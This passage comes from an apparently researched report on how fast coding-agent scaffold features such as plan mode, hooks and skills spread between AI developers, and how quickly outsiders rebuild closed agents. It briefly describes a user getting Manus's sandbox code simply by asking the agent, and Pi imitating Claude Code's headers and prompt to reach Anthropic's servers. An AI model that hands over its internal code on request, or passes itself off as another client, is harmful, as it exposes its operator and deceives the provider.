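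The starting point for terminal agents is also open to reasonable disagreement. Aider, an open-source program that edits code from the command line, dates from 2023. If it counts as the first terminal coding agent, large companies took well over a year to follow. The table starts with Claude Code because Aider is more like a programming partner that responds to each request than an agent that works through a long task alone.

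How long persistent goals took to reach rival products depends on how much of the feature a follower must reproduce. In OpenHands, a second model judges each finished run and either sends the agent back to work or lets it stop. Barbaste and colleagues describe this as a `/goal` feature, but the Codex version also lets a user pause a goal and resume it later. Anthropic's changelog for November 2026 includes a `/loop` command that lets Claude Code schedule its own next turn. It does part of the same job, but it is hard to say whether it is equivalent.

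Session rewind may differ between products. Anthropic introduced `/rewind` as a way to undo code changes. Google described its version as a way to move through a session's history, without mentioning files. The difference would matter to a user who wants to recover a deleted file.

### Features that nobody has copied yet

The table includes only features that at least one rival adopted, which makes the median too short. Suppose a developer releases five features on the same day, and 300 days later rivals have copied three of them, after 40, 90 and 150 days. The median is 90 days for the three copied features, but 150 days for all five, because the other two will take more than 300 days if they are copied at all.

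If the observer counts only the three copied features, whose lags are 40, 90 and 150 days, the median lag is 90 days. The lags of the two uncopied features are unknown, but both must be longer than 300 days, so the median of all five is the third-shortest lag, 150 days. Leaving out the uncopied features therefore cuts the median by 40%.

Statisticians call such lags right-censored, because the observation ended before the event happened. The correction is simple here because all five features came out on the same day. If a feature had come out three weeks before the check and not yet reached a rival, we would know only that its lag exceeds three weeks. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can handle features with different release dates.

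Real scaffolds have many features that rivals haven't copied. Barbaste and colleagues list 29 recurring designs in the scaffolds they read, and in July 2026 five of these were each used by only one scaffold. For example, only Hermes compacts a long conversation by starting a new session and keeping the earlier ones searchable. If all five had been public for more than four months by then, adding them to the nine features in the table would raise the median lag to the first follower from 93 to about 110 days.

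A feature can go uncopied even if it is easy to copy. Aider builds a ranked map of a project's functions and files so that the model can see the most relevant ones. Its source code is public, yet none of the other ten scaffolds had a ranked map in July 2026, and most relied on fast text search instead. Their developers may have decided that a map was not worth maintaining.

### Other weaknesses in the dates

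Release dates leave out private use, and they can also miss the first day of public use. In a thread on Cursor's user forum, *Discussion*, users who already had version 1.7 complained that they could not find its release notes. One of them was running a test build of version 1.8 dated 25 September 2025, six days before the launch date in the table.

Some changelog dates are unreliable. Anthropic lists more than a dozen early releases of Claude Code under 2 April 2025, and several more under 24 June. Those look like the dates when someone added old notes in batches. Claude Code may have had plan mode well before 24 June, in which case the rivals that added it later took longer than the table shows.

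A company may also announce a feature before most users can rely on it. Gemini CLI first offered skills on 7 January 2026 as an experiment that users had to switch on in a preview version, and Google enabled them by default on 20 January. Plan mode took four weeks to make the same move, from 17 February to 17 March. To-do lists, which help an agent keep track of a long task, went from an optional experiment in September 2025 to a headline feature six weeks later, in November. OpenAI still listed persistent goals as experimental in its notes in early May 2026, and had turned them on by default by 21 May. If the lag is measured to the date a follower enabled the feature by default, it rises from 83 days to 96 for skills, and from 238 days to 266 between Claude Code's plan mode and Google's.

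The "by" dates have the opposite effect, making followers look slower than they were, especially Codex, which has seven of them. OpenAI may have adopted some features months before the dates in the table, so the median for the last follower is less reliable than the median for the first.

The choice of features probably matters most. All nine are visible to users, have a recognisable name and were popular enough for several companies to want them. An improvement to how a scaffold handles errors or arranges a prompt has none of these traits. Rivals might never notice it, or they might adopt it unannounced within days, and nobody could tell which from a changelog.

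### Ninety days of source code

Source code avoids some of these problems because it includes features that companies never announce. Barbaste and colleagues read eight scaffolds in April 2026 and newer versions of them in July. The eight were the four products from model developers (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) and four open-source projects (OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent and OpenClaw). In July they added Hermes, Pi and OpenCode, bringing the total to eleven.

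They then counted how many scaffolds had certain features at each reading. One feature was deferred tool loading, in which the scaffold first gives the model only a short list of tools, then supplies a tool's full instructions when the model needs them. This saves a lot of space in the model's context when an agent has dozens of tools.

| Feature | Scaffolds with it, April 2026 | Scaffolds with it, July 2026 |
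|---|---|---|
| Deferred tool loading | 1 | 3 |
| Read-only plan mode, in the four model developers' products | 2 | 4 |
| Saved checkpoints of files after each turn | 1 | 3 |
| Scheduling that runs only safe tool calls in parallel | 1 | 2 |

The number of scaffolds that use a model to approve or reject commands also rose from one to two. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the half-life of a distinctive feature "is currently measurable in weeks".

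The counts overstate how much the features spread in those ninety days, partly because the July sample was larger. The three scaffolds with deferred tool loading in July were Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, but Hermes was not in the April sample and may already have had the feature. Among the original eight scaffolds, the count rose from one to two. The checkpoint count rose by two because the July sample added Hermes and OpenCode. Among the original eight, only Mistral Vibe had checkpoints in April or July.

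The April reading also seems to have missed existing features. Google released plan mode in Gemini CLI on 17 February 2026, and Codex had one that month too. With Claude Code, at least three of the four products had plan mode before April, but the paper counts two. Similarly, Barbaste and colleagues describe hooks as distinctive to Claude Code in April and present in nine of eleven scaffolds by July, but Gemini CLI had hooks by January and Codex by March. Claude Code's rewind command is missing from their list of scaffolds with checkpoints, although Anthropic had released it the previous September.

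Stricter definitions might explain some of these differences. For instance, a plan mode that only instructs the model not to edit files is weaker than one in which the scaffold blocks the edits. The April versions may also have been slightly old. Barbaste and colleagues acknowledge that they revised three of their April conclusions, partly because of evidence they could not see at the time.

The comparison could detect features that spread from Claude Code to other products, but not features that Anthropic adopted from them, because the newest Claude Code source code available in July was still the March snapshot. Two of the other scaffolds were also unlikely to copy features from rivals. Aider's developers had almost stopped adding features, with 18 changes in the whole period, and mini-SWE-agent is small on purpose.

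Despite these problems, the paper gives good evidence that some of the scaffolds it studies can change very quickly. Codex's source code grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million in the three months, and Mistral Vibe's grew by 77%. A company that can change its code this quickly probably has the capacity to build a rival's feature if it wants to.

### Is the half-life really a matter of weeks?

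The half-life of a distinctive feature can mean the time by which half of all such features have at least one imitator. By that definition, the dated table gives a half-life of 93 days, or about 13 weeks. Barbaste and colleagues' claim is therefore right in that the lag is well under a year, but "about three months" describes it better than "weeks". Only bundles had a lag of less than seven weeks, probably because rivals were developing them at the same time.

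Their own comparison supports a similar figure. At the April reading, seven designs apparently each appeared in only one of the original eight scaffolds. By July, three had spread within the group: deferred tool loading, approval by a model, and the scheduling of parallel tool calls. The other four had not: Mistral Vibe's file checkpoints, its chain of rules that run on every turn, Aider's ranked map, and Gemini CLI's protocol for letting agents from different companies work together.

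Four of the seven designs were thus still unique after 90 days. If designs lose their uniqueness at a constant rate, the share that remains unique after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. Setting this equal to 4/7 at *t* = 90 gives *h* = 90/log₂(7/4), or about 111 days. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the count. If one more design had spread, the half-life would be 74 days, and if one fewer had, it would be 185. But the estimate is close to the 93 days from the changelogs, and it includes designs that nobody copied.

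The median time for a feature to reach the last dated follower among large rivals is 214 days, or about seven months. The lead as defined here ends earlier, on the first follower's date, which is the relevant date for a developer that wants time in which nobody else has an equivalent. The last follower's date is more useful for judging when a feature has become standard across the industry.

### How long whole models take

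For comparison, rivals once needed years to match a leading language model. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it had built to match GPT-3, and made the weights available to researchers.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is now much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The scores come from an index that combines several benchmarks on a common scale.

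| Open-weight model | Days behind the closed frontier at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

An open-weight model's gap is smallest at release and grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka points out that labs may also have reached these scores earlier with private models.

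Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

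A new scaffold feature therefore takes about as long to reach its first rival product as open-weight models take to match a closed model's overall performance. This is surprising, because training a competitive model requires enormous computing power and adding hooks to a coding agent does not. However, the scaffold lag measures feature parity, while the model lag measures performance parity. Model developers also have a strong reason to match a rival's scores as soon as they can, whereas a company may put off adding a feature for months because its customers have not asked for it.

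The closed developers' models are much closer in capability to each other than to the open-weight ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities in October 2026. When the leading models are equally capable, even a three-month lead on a scaffolding feature could give one company the better agent, if the feature improves what the agent can do. But most of the nine features here mainly make agents easier to control, extend or correct.

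## How do scaffold ideas get from one developer to another?

Release dates show that rivals usually match a new scaffold feature within a few months, but not how the rivals got the idea. An engineer might have read the first developer's code, tried the product, talked to someone who built it, or had the same idea independently. The difference matters because secrecy blocks some of these routes and has no effect on others.

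### The main routes

Scaffold ideas spread most directly through open-source code. Google published Gemini CLI under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code, so Alibaba could build Qwen Code by forking it, which means copying the whole project and developing a separate version. Alibaba therefore didn't have to work out how Gemini CLI handled tools or context. Google later moved to the closed-source Antigravity CLI, but this protects only newer work. Rivals can still use version 0.50.0 of Gemini CLI, from July 2026, which Barbaste and colleagues regard as the last major open version of that product line.

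Companies also explain their methods in public. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic published four articles on building agents. One describes a research system in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to several subagents that work in parallel. Anthropic reported that this system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation and used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Rivals could therefore learn the design, its benefit and its approximate token use without running the experiment themselves.

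Eight of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied now have this kind of delegation built in. The study doesn't settle whether Anthropic's articles influenced the other developers or simply described what everyone was finding out. Anthropic also warned in its article on the research system that coding offers less parallel work than research. Developers used the pattern for coding anyway, though mostly to explore a project rather than edit it.

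OpenAI's articles on Codex can be useful even though the source code is public. For example, the code contains the fix for the tool-order bug that Bolin describes, but someone reading the code might not realise that the order mattered.

Shared standards spread the outer form of an idea. Of the eleven scaffolds, nine support skills in the common `SKILL.md` format, and eight support MCP. OpenCode searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills, so a skill written for Claude Code works in OpenCode unchanged. Developers still choose which standards to accept. Pi supports skills but deliberately omits MCP, and its documentation advises users to write command-line tools with instruction files instead.

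The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) makes some copying unnecessary. It was designed to let a code editor run any compatible agent, and six of the eleven scaffolds support it. OpenHands uses it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside its own sessions, so its users get a rival's scaffold without the OpenHands developers having to reproduce it.

A rival can also learn a great deal by using the product, since anyone who tries a feature like plan mode can see what it does. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenAI adopted the way Claude Code's plan mode works for the user. A developer who has only used the feature must still work out how to build it, but there may be several easy ways to do so. OpenCode, for example, builds its plan mode from permission rules and a reminder in the prompt.

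Prompts and tool definitions are within the user's reach as well, because a coding agent sends them from the user's machine to the model. Pi lets people use their Claude subscriptions by presenting itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. It imitates Claude Code's identifying headers, the opening of its prompt and the capitalisation of its tool names. All three appear in the traffic that leaves a Claude Code user's computer. (Training a model on a rival's outputs is a different matter, since it passes on behaviour and not software.)

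Finally, people who change employers can take unwritten knowledge with them. There is little public evidence of this among AI developers, because neither the employee nor the new employer has a reason to advertise it. The most visible case is an acquisition. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, announced in June that it would buy Cursor's developer for $60 billion and has since done so, so the teams behind Cursor and Grok Build now have the same owner.

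Engineers can share what they know without changing jobs. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes informal networks in which engineers at competing firms traded proprietary know-how, often after meeting at professional conferences. In at least one industry, almost all were willing to do this.

The threat of a lawsuit can limit what people take with them when they change jobs. According to a summary by SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, Agarwal and colleagues found that a semiconductor firm's reputation for suing could stop former employees from using its knowledge elsewhere, particularly if the new employer was too small to pay for a legal dispute. Large AI developers can afford the lawyers, so the threat probably deters them less than it would a start-up.

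### How much outsiders can see of each layer

These routes reach some parts of an agent system much more easily than others. The table ranks four layers from most to least visible.

| Layer | What an outsider can observe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped client | The program, the files it writes and the text it sends | The session files that Claude Code saves on the user's disk |
| Server-side orchestration | Requests, replies, speed and price | Mistral's tests of different prompts on different groups of users |
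| Internal-only tools | Nothing, unless the company or an employee describes them | Features that work only in builds for the company's own staff |
| Unwritten know-how | Nothing directly, and colleagues may struggle to explain it | A sense of which experiments are worth running |

A single feature can span several layers. A Mistral Vibe user can read the prompt the scaffold sends, but not the test results that led Mistral to choose it. Without those results, a rival that copies the wording won't know which sentences it can safely change when it uses another model.

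Which knowledge spreads most easily changes when people move between developers. An engineer who leaves can't legally take the source code, but will remember which designs failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that compares AI with the early history of nuclear weapons, argues that spies can pass on simple, abstract ideas most easily, while research taste, the ability to pick promising problems, is very hard to transfer without moving the researcher.

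Some advantages of the server side don't depend on secrecy. Codex fetches each model's settings from OpenAI, so the company can adjust prompts and tools on the day it releases a model. Barbaste and colleagues found that scaffolds built for many providers can reproduce most of the optimisations in the model developers' own products, but can't adjust everything at once in this way. Only the company that makes the model can do that, even though the method is widely known.

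### Traces of copying in source code

Source code sometimes contains evidence of where an idea came from, especially in its names. Several scaffolds let users run a hook before or after a tool call, an idea obvious enough that two teams could have it separately. Claude Code calls these hooks `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`. Mistral Vibe's versions, `before_tool` and `after_tool`, could be imitation or coincidence. Codex uses exactly the same names as Claude Code for its hook events, and two teams would be unlikely to choose a whole set of identical names by chance.

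OpenAI also built an importer for people who switch from Claude Code. It finds the sessions Claude Code saved on the user's disk, converts them into Codex's format and records what it has imported. It then offers to translate the user's settings.

OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugins, and Codex also accepts their format. OpenHands looks for a plugin's description in a folder named either `.claude-plugin` or `.plugin`. According to *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), a Claude Code plugin can include specialised agents, default settings and hooks, which are stored in `hooks/hooks.json`. A separate file, `marketplace.json`, lists the plugins available from one source.

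The OpenHands tool for starting a subagent also resembles Claude Code's. Both take a prompt, a description and a subagent type, and both can resume earlier work.

The comments in Hermes's source code acknowledge borrowing more openly. They credit OpenCode for how Hermes finds the passage to edit, Codex for the approval system, OpenClaw for the prompt given to an agent that manages others, and Goose, an open-source agent first developed by the payments company Block, for the hints about context.

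Most of these traces involve interfaces that a company can't keep secret. People who write hooks and plugins for Claude Code need to know the names and file formats, so Anthropic has to disclose them. Rivals could therefore learn these details without the accidental leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026. They copied the interfaces largely for compatibility, since customers are more likely to switch if their old plugins and sessions still work.

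Hermes's comments are better evidence that developers copy the internal workings of scaffolds. All four credited projects are open source, which fits the idea that secrecy makes copying harder. But a developer who had copied from a closed product would have good reason not to mention it in a comment.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude from their ninety-day comparison that the similarities they saw in April 2026 mostly came from independent work, and that by July developers were imitating each other. The July traces support the claim of imitation. It is less certain that the April similarities were mostly independent, because a developer can copy an idea and rename everything, which leaves no trace.

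### Three scaffolds that grew more alike

In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) tried to separate copying from independent discovery by comparing the source code and development history of three open-source scaffolds whose designers had very different aims. Deep Agents, from the software company LangChain, came with planning, memory, subagents and much else built in. Pi's developers wanted the smallest useful scaffold, with four tools and a very short prompt. DeepSeek built its scaffold, dsh, from about 230 plugins so that users can replace any part of it, including the agent loop.

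Deep Agents and Pi then became more alike. LangChain removed Deep Agents' standard prompt and most of its instructions on using tools, and made planning an option for one model instead of a default. Pi's developers had rejected subagents and compaction, but later left room for subagents in its session design and wrote two versions of compaction. Pi's agent package is still only 2,368 lines, but the whole project has grown to about 146,000.

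Dai found five elements in all three scaffolds:

| Shared element | Deep Agents | Pi | dsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple or borrowed agent loop | Uses the loop from LangGraph, another LangChain product | One file of 796 lines | 515 lines, replaceable through a setting |
| A session record that grows without being overwritten, so that the session can be replayed | Partly: compaction keeps the history, but recovery rewrites messages | Compaction adds an entry that marks where replay starts | Checks that the log accounts for everything the model saw |
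| Differences between models stored as data | A profile for each model | A catalogue of quirks | Settings, plus checks while the program runs |
| Instructions loaded only when needed | An index of skills | Command-line tools with instruction files | Short entries, with a note of what each plugin costs in tokens |
| Defined places to attach extensions | Separate slots for processing steps, storage and model profiles | A list of events and registries of components | Named services that plugins provide |

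Dai attributes the convergence to three mechanisms. One is parallel discovery, in which teams reach the same design separately. The session record is the main example. Pi's developers needed a way to recover after a crash, while LangChain wanted to use less storage when saving progress. A scaffold that saves the whole conversation after each of *n* messages stores 1 + 2 + … + *n* messages in total, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For a session of 100 messages, that is 5,050 stored messages, compared with 100 if the scaffold saves only what is new.

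Another mechanism is diffusion, in which one team learns of an idea from another. LangChain and Pi's developers both adopted `AGENTS.md`, a file where users write instructions for whatever agent works on their project. A team wouldn't arrive at the same name on its own, though it might separately decide that users need such a file.

The third way is to reuse code directly. DeepSeek's scaffold connects to many companies' models through a component that runs on a package published by Pi's developers. The package contains Pi's catalogue of model quirks, so DeepSeek uses the catalogue itself rather than an imitation.

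The evidence for diffusion and reuse is strong because names and software dependencies are easy to check. Parallel discovery is harder to establish. Pi's developers and LangChain had different reasons for changing their session records, but the code of both projects was public and each team knew of the other's work, so one could have borrowed the solution from the other. Dai does not claim that they invented it independently. Both teams could also have taken the idea from databases, which used logs of this kind long before AI agents existed, and that would not fit neatly into any of the three mechanisms.

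Three scaffolds can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Dai chose well-known projects with public code, where borrowing is easy and legal, so the balance may be quite different among closed products. Dai drew up the list of five elements from reading Deep Agents and Pi, then checked it against dsh. That was not an independent test, because dsh uses some of Pi's code.

Some of the elements are also so broad that a short loop and a loop borrowed from another product count as the same element. One person did the analysis, using AI agents to help search the code, and read dsh less closely than the other two. Dai acknowledges most of these limits and plans a larger study with repeated, independent readings.

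The three scaffolds still differ where their users want different things. DeepSeek's can confine commands to a sandbox and doesn't run them if the sandbox is unavailable. Pi has no sandbox because its developers expect users who want one to set it up themselves. Pi's developers could read DeepSeek's code at any time, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference.

### What secrecy can slow down

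Secrecy slows the spread of scaffold ideas and makes literal reuse almost impossible, but a rival can still come up with the same idea. Suppose a rival needs 8 weeks to copy a feature by studying the original, or 30 weeks to develop it unaided. Hiding everything would extend the first developer's lead from 8 weeks to 30, a gain of 22 weeks. If the rival needed only 10 weeks to develop the feature unaided, the gain would be only 2 weeks.

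Having more rivals shortens the lead further, because the lead ends when the first of them finds the idea. Suppose four rivals work independently, each with the same constant chance per week of finding it. If each would take 40 weeks on average, the first would find it after an average of 10 weeks. Real developers don't work independently, but more rivals still shorten the lead.

Installable bundles may be a real example of such a short lead. Google and Anthropic released theirs within days of each other, so Google could not have gained much by hiding its code.

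Releasing a product also helps rivals that never see inside it. They learn that the idea works and that customers want it, so they can stop considering alternatives and assign engineers to build it. This helps most when rivals were mainly unsure whether the idea was worth trying. For example, once users had seen an agent write a plan and wait for approval, a competent team could build its own version. Knowing that a good version exists saves much less work when the feature is something like error handling that took hundreds of failed experiments to tune.

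American officials had a similar disagreement about the atomic bomb. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the weapon. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, thought the most technical details were the secrets worth protecting. Critics thought even a general outline would save the Soviet Union time.

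*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin's judgement that the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve, and it contained hints about which methods might work. Spies supplied many of the missing details, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. The essay concludes that spying probably saved the Soviet Union some time, but that the country could have built a bomb within a few years without spies.

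### How quickly secrets leak in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned of their work. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

Coding-agent features seem to spread faster, since the first rival typically has a working version about three months after release. But the two figures measure different things. Information about a product can leak during development, so some of Mansfield's year may have passed before the product went on sale. The three months for coding agents, on the other hand, includes the time a rival spends building its version. Software that runs on a customer's computer is also unusually easy to examine.

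*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) analyses a later survey, carried out in 1994, of managers at 1,478 American manufacturing research labs. They estimated the share of their labs' innovations for which each form of protection had been effective, including secrecy and lead time, the advantage of reaching the market first.

| Form of protection | New products | New processes |
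|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing ability | 46% | 43% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy protected products about as well as lead time did, and it was clearly the best protection for processes, the methods a company uses to make things. Cohen and colleagues explain that companies can hide processes more easily because the public sees less of them. But secrecy scored the same for both, and it ranked first for processes because the other forms of protection scored lower there. Computer makers relied more on speed. For their new products, lead time scored 61% and secrecy 44%, although only 25 labs from that industry answered.

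These are managers' own estimates from more than thirty years ago, and the survey did not include companies that only made software. It also counted innovations without weighting them by value, so secrecy could have protected a few very profitable inventions and still scored low.

The distinction between products and processes fits agent systems fairly well. A shipped coding agent is a product that rivals can buy and take apart. The tools that a developer's own researchers use to run experiments are closer to a factory process, and the developer can use them for years without showing them to customers. Secrecy has a better chance of working for these tools than for any other part of the scaffold, although in Mansfield's sample the details of new processes also tended to leak within about a year.

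## How quickly do outsiders rebuild a closed agent?

Outsiders can usually build a working imitation of a closed agent within days or weeks of its announcement, even without its code. In four prominent cases from 2024 and 2025, the first rebuild took between one day and about five weeks. Matching the original's results took three weeks in one case and about four months in another. In the other two, the first rebuild either scored lower or had no published score.

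The four originals were:

- Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition.
- Deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web for answers and writes a report.
- Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese start-up.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms.

| Original | Announced | Rebuild | Time to a working rebuild | Benchmark | Original's score | Rebuild's score |
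|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 12 Mar 2024 | SWE-agent | 21 days | SWE-bench | 13.86% | 12.29% |
| Deep research | early Feb 2025 | Open Deep Research | about 1 day | GAIA | 67.36% | 55.15% |
| Manus | early Mar 2025 | OpenManus | a few days at most | – | – | – |
| AlphaEvolve | 14 May 2025 | OpenEvolve | at most 36 days | Packing 26 circles | 2.635 | about 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | 14 May 2025 | ShinkaEvolve | about 4 months | Packing 26 circles | 2.635 | 2.636 |

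The models behind these scores are long out of date. The comparisons are still useful because each rebuild used models from roughly the same period as the original.

### Devin: the same score in three weeks

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented Devin through demonstrations, a short list of its tools and a benchmark score. The tools were a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox. Most people could only join a waiting list.

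Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained the score. Devin attempted a random 570 of the 2,294 problems in SWE-bench, with 45 minutes for each, and resolved 79 (13.9%). The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told it which files to edit. Cognition released its test software and Devin's edits, but not the agent or the name of the model behind it.

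SWE-agent, an open-source agent from Princeton, came out on 2 April 2024, according to noze's *SWE-agent*. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) report in *SWE-agent* that it resolved 12.29% of the full benchmark. Devin resolved 13.86% of a random sample of 570 tasks. Its lead of 1.6 points is too small to mean much, because the standard error of its score is √(0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570), or about 1.4 points, and a different sample could easily have erased the difference.

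SWE-agent matched Devin's performance on this benchmark before it came close to matching Devin's range of features. Devin could also build a website, put it online and discuss the work with its user, while SWE-agent focused on repairing code.

Three weeks is also very little time to design an agent and test it on more than 2,000 problems. The Princeton researchers had helped create SWE-bench, and they had probably begun their agent before Cognition announced Devin. If so, they developed it independently, and greater secrecy about Devin would not have delayed it. OpenDevin, by contrast, was a deliberate imitation. Volunteers started it the month Devin was announced, and it later became OpenHands.

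There was no clear performance gap to attribute to the scaffold or the model. However, *SWE-agent* does measure its own scaffold's contribution. On 300 of the problems, the agent solved 10.7 percentage points more with purpose-built commands for viewing, searching and editing files than with an ordinary Linux command line. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5% of the tasks with the same commands, although they had not been designed for it. A small university team could thus reproduce most of Devin's improvement over earlier systems by giving an available model a better way to work with files.

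Newer models no longer need those special commands, as mini-SWE-agent's results show, and OpenHands now competes with the closed products.

### Deep research: a rebuild in a day, but a lower score

Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's deep research and published the result, Open Deep Research, on 4 February 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), OpenAI had released its product the day before. Outsiders could use the product and read OpenAI's description of it, including its scores on the GAIA benchmark, but they could not see the code.

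The rebuild could browse the web, search through pages, work with files and run calculations. A day was enough to reproduce the main functions, but the rebuild's accuracy on GAIA was about 12 points lower than OpenAI's. According to *Agents Go Deep*, the previous best score was 63.64%, so an existing system was much closer to OpenAI's than the rebuild was. Hugging Face described its 55% as the best result submitted by a system that answered each question only once, which suggests that some of the higher scores relied on several attempts.

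Both the model and the scaffold probably contributed to the gap. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reports that OpenAI used its o3 model, trained for web tasks through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Hugging Face used o1, an older OpenAI model without that training. Its team also acknowledged that the agent's handling of web pages, which is part of the scaffold, needed work.

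Running OpenAI's specially trained model in Hugging Face's scaffold would have been the simplest way to separate the two causes, but outsiders could not get that model in February 2025. Later GAIA results differ greatly between scaffolds, which suggests that a better scaffold alone might have closed much of the gap.

Google had already released a product with the same name as OpenAI's in December 2024, and the open-source gpt-researcher had offered automated web research since 2023. The general design was therefore known before Hugging Face spent a day rebuilding the agent, and OpenAI's secrecy protected only its particular version.

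Later developers also worked on the model. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source model Alibaba built for long research tasks. Its developers reported that it was faster and cheaper than other agents capable of complex research. Developers can now download both a scaffold and a model suited to the job, which Hugging Face could not do in February 2025.

### Manus: a closed agent made from available parts

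Manus attracted a great deal of attention in March 2025, although few people could use it. United Nations University's *Manus leading the charge in autonomous AI* describes a closed test version, promotional claims that it outperformed competitors, and a design that split work among specialised subagents. Those public descriptions gave a small team enough information to start copying Manus.

Liang, Xiang and colleagues report in *OpenManus* that they had a prototype within three hours, and they call it "a simple implementation". *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days* (Thompson) dates the launch to 6 March. The speed is less surprising because the team came from MetaGPT, an existing open-source project for building groups of agents, and already had experience with this type of agent.

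By 10 March, outsiders also knew a lot about how Manus worked. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that a user got code from the agent's sandbox just by asking for it. The code showed that Manus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program for controlling a web browser. Yichao Ji, the chief researcher at Manus, confirmed the basic design and added that the sandbox code was only lightly disguised.

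This would have been an ideal case for separating the scaffold's effect from the model's, because anyone could pay to use Claude Sonnet and both agents could have been compared on the same model. But OpenManus seems to have no published benchmark score. The three-hour figure is good evidence of how quickly a team can build something that looks similar, but it doesn't show whether users would get equally good work from it.

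The OpenManus team later started OpenManus-RL, a project that applies reinforcement learning to agents. Like Alibaba, the team moved from building a scaffold to training the model that runs inside one.

### AlphaEvolve: four months in public, more than a year in private

AlphaEvolve begins with a program and an automatic way to score it. A language model suggests a change, the system runs and scores the new version, and promising versions go into later prompts along with feedback. This cycle can repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Google DeepMind published a paper explaining the method but did not release the code.

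One of the paper's test problems became a convenient benchmark for outsiders. *OpenEvolve*, a presentation by Sharma, describes the task as placing 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached about 2.635, compared with about 2.634 for the best human result.

Sharma's open-source rebuild, OpenEvolve, was available by 19 June 2025, when Wong (2025) reported that it had reached 99.94% of AlphaEvolve's result. This had required manual changes to the prompts and a two-stage search. The 0.06% shortfall is about 0.0016, roughly the size of AlphaEvolve's entire improvement on the best human packing, so the percentage makes the rebuild look closer than it was. OpenEvolve had the same kind of search loop as AlphaEvolve within five weeks, but on this problem it had not yet reproduced the advance that made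 AlphaEvolve interesting.

Wong soon built another version as a personal project and got a better packing than OpenEvolve had. In September 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's result. The paper *ShinkaEvolve* reports that the search needed only 150 attempts.

The improvement came from three changes to the search, listed in the *ShinkaEvolve* abstract. The system balances building on its best programs with exploring less promising ones. It rejects new programs without testing them if they are too similar to those it has already tried. It also uses several language models and sends more requests to whichever has been producing the most useful suggestions. All three changes are to the scaffold, and none required training a new model.

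Later results suggest that either the scaffold or the model can hold such a system back. Wizwand's *Mathematical Optimization on Circle Packing Square n=26*, an automatically compiled table of published results, has these best scores from February 2026:

| Scaffold | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.541 | 2.541 |
| GEPA | 2.628 | 2.621 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.541 | 2.636 |
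| AdaEvolve | 2.636 | 2.636 |

Changing the model made no difference to OpenEvolve's best score but raised ShinkaEvolve's to the record level. With GPT-5, replacing ShinkaEvolve with AdaEvolve also raised the best score to that level. These scores are the best of several runs, so luck also matters. ShinkaEvolve's average with GPT-5 was only 2.464, and OpenEvolve scored lower here than it had with manual help in 2025.

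Open-source systems have caught up with AlphaEvolve on circle packing. OpenEvolve's package page now reports that it matches AlphaEvolve's published result. But circle packing is only one of AlphaEvolve's tasks, and its results are easy to check. Outsiders cannot compare their systems with AlphaEvolve on Google's own data centres.

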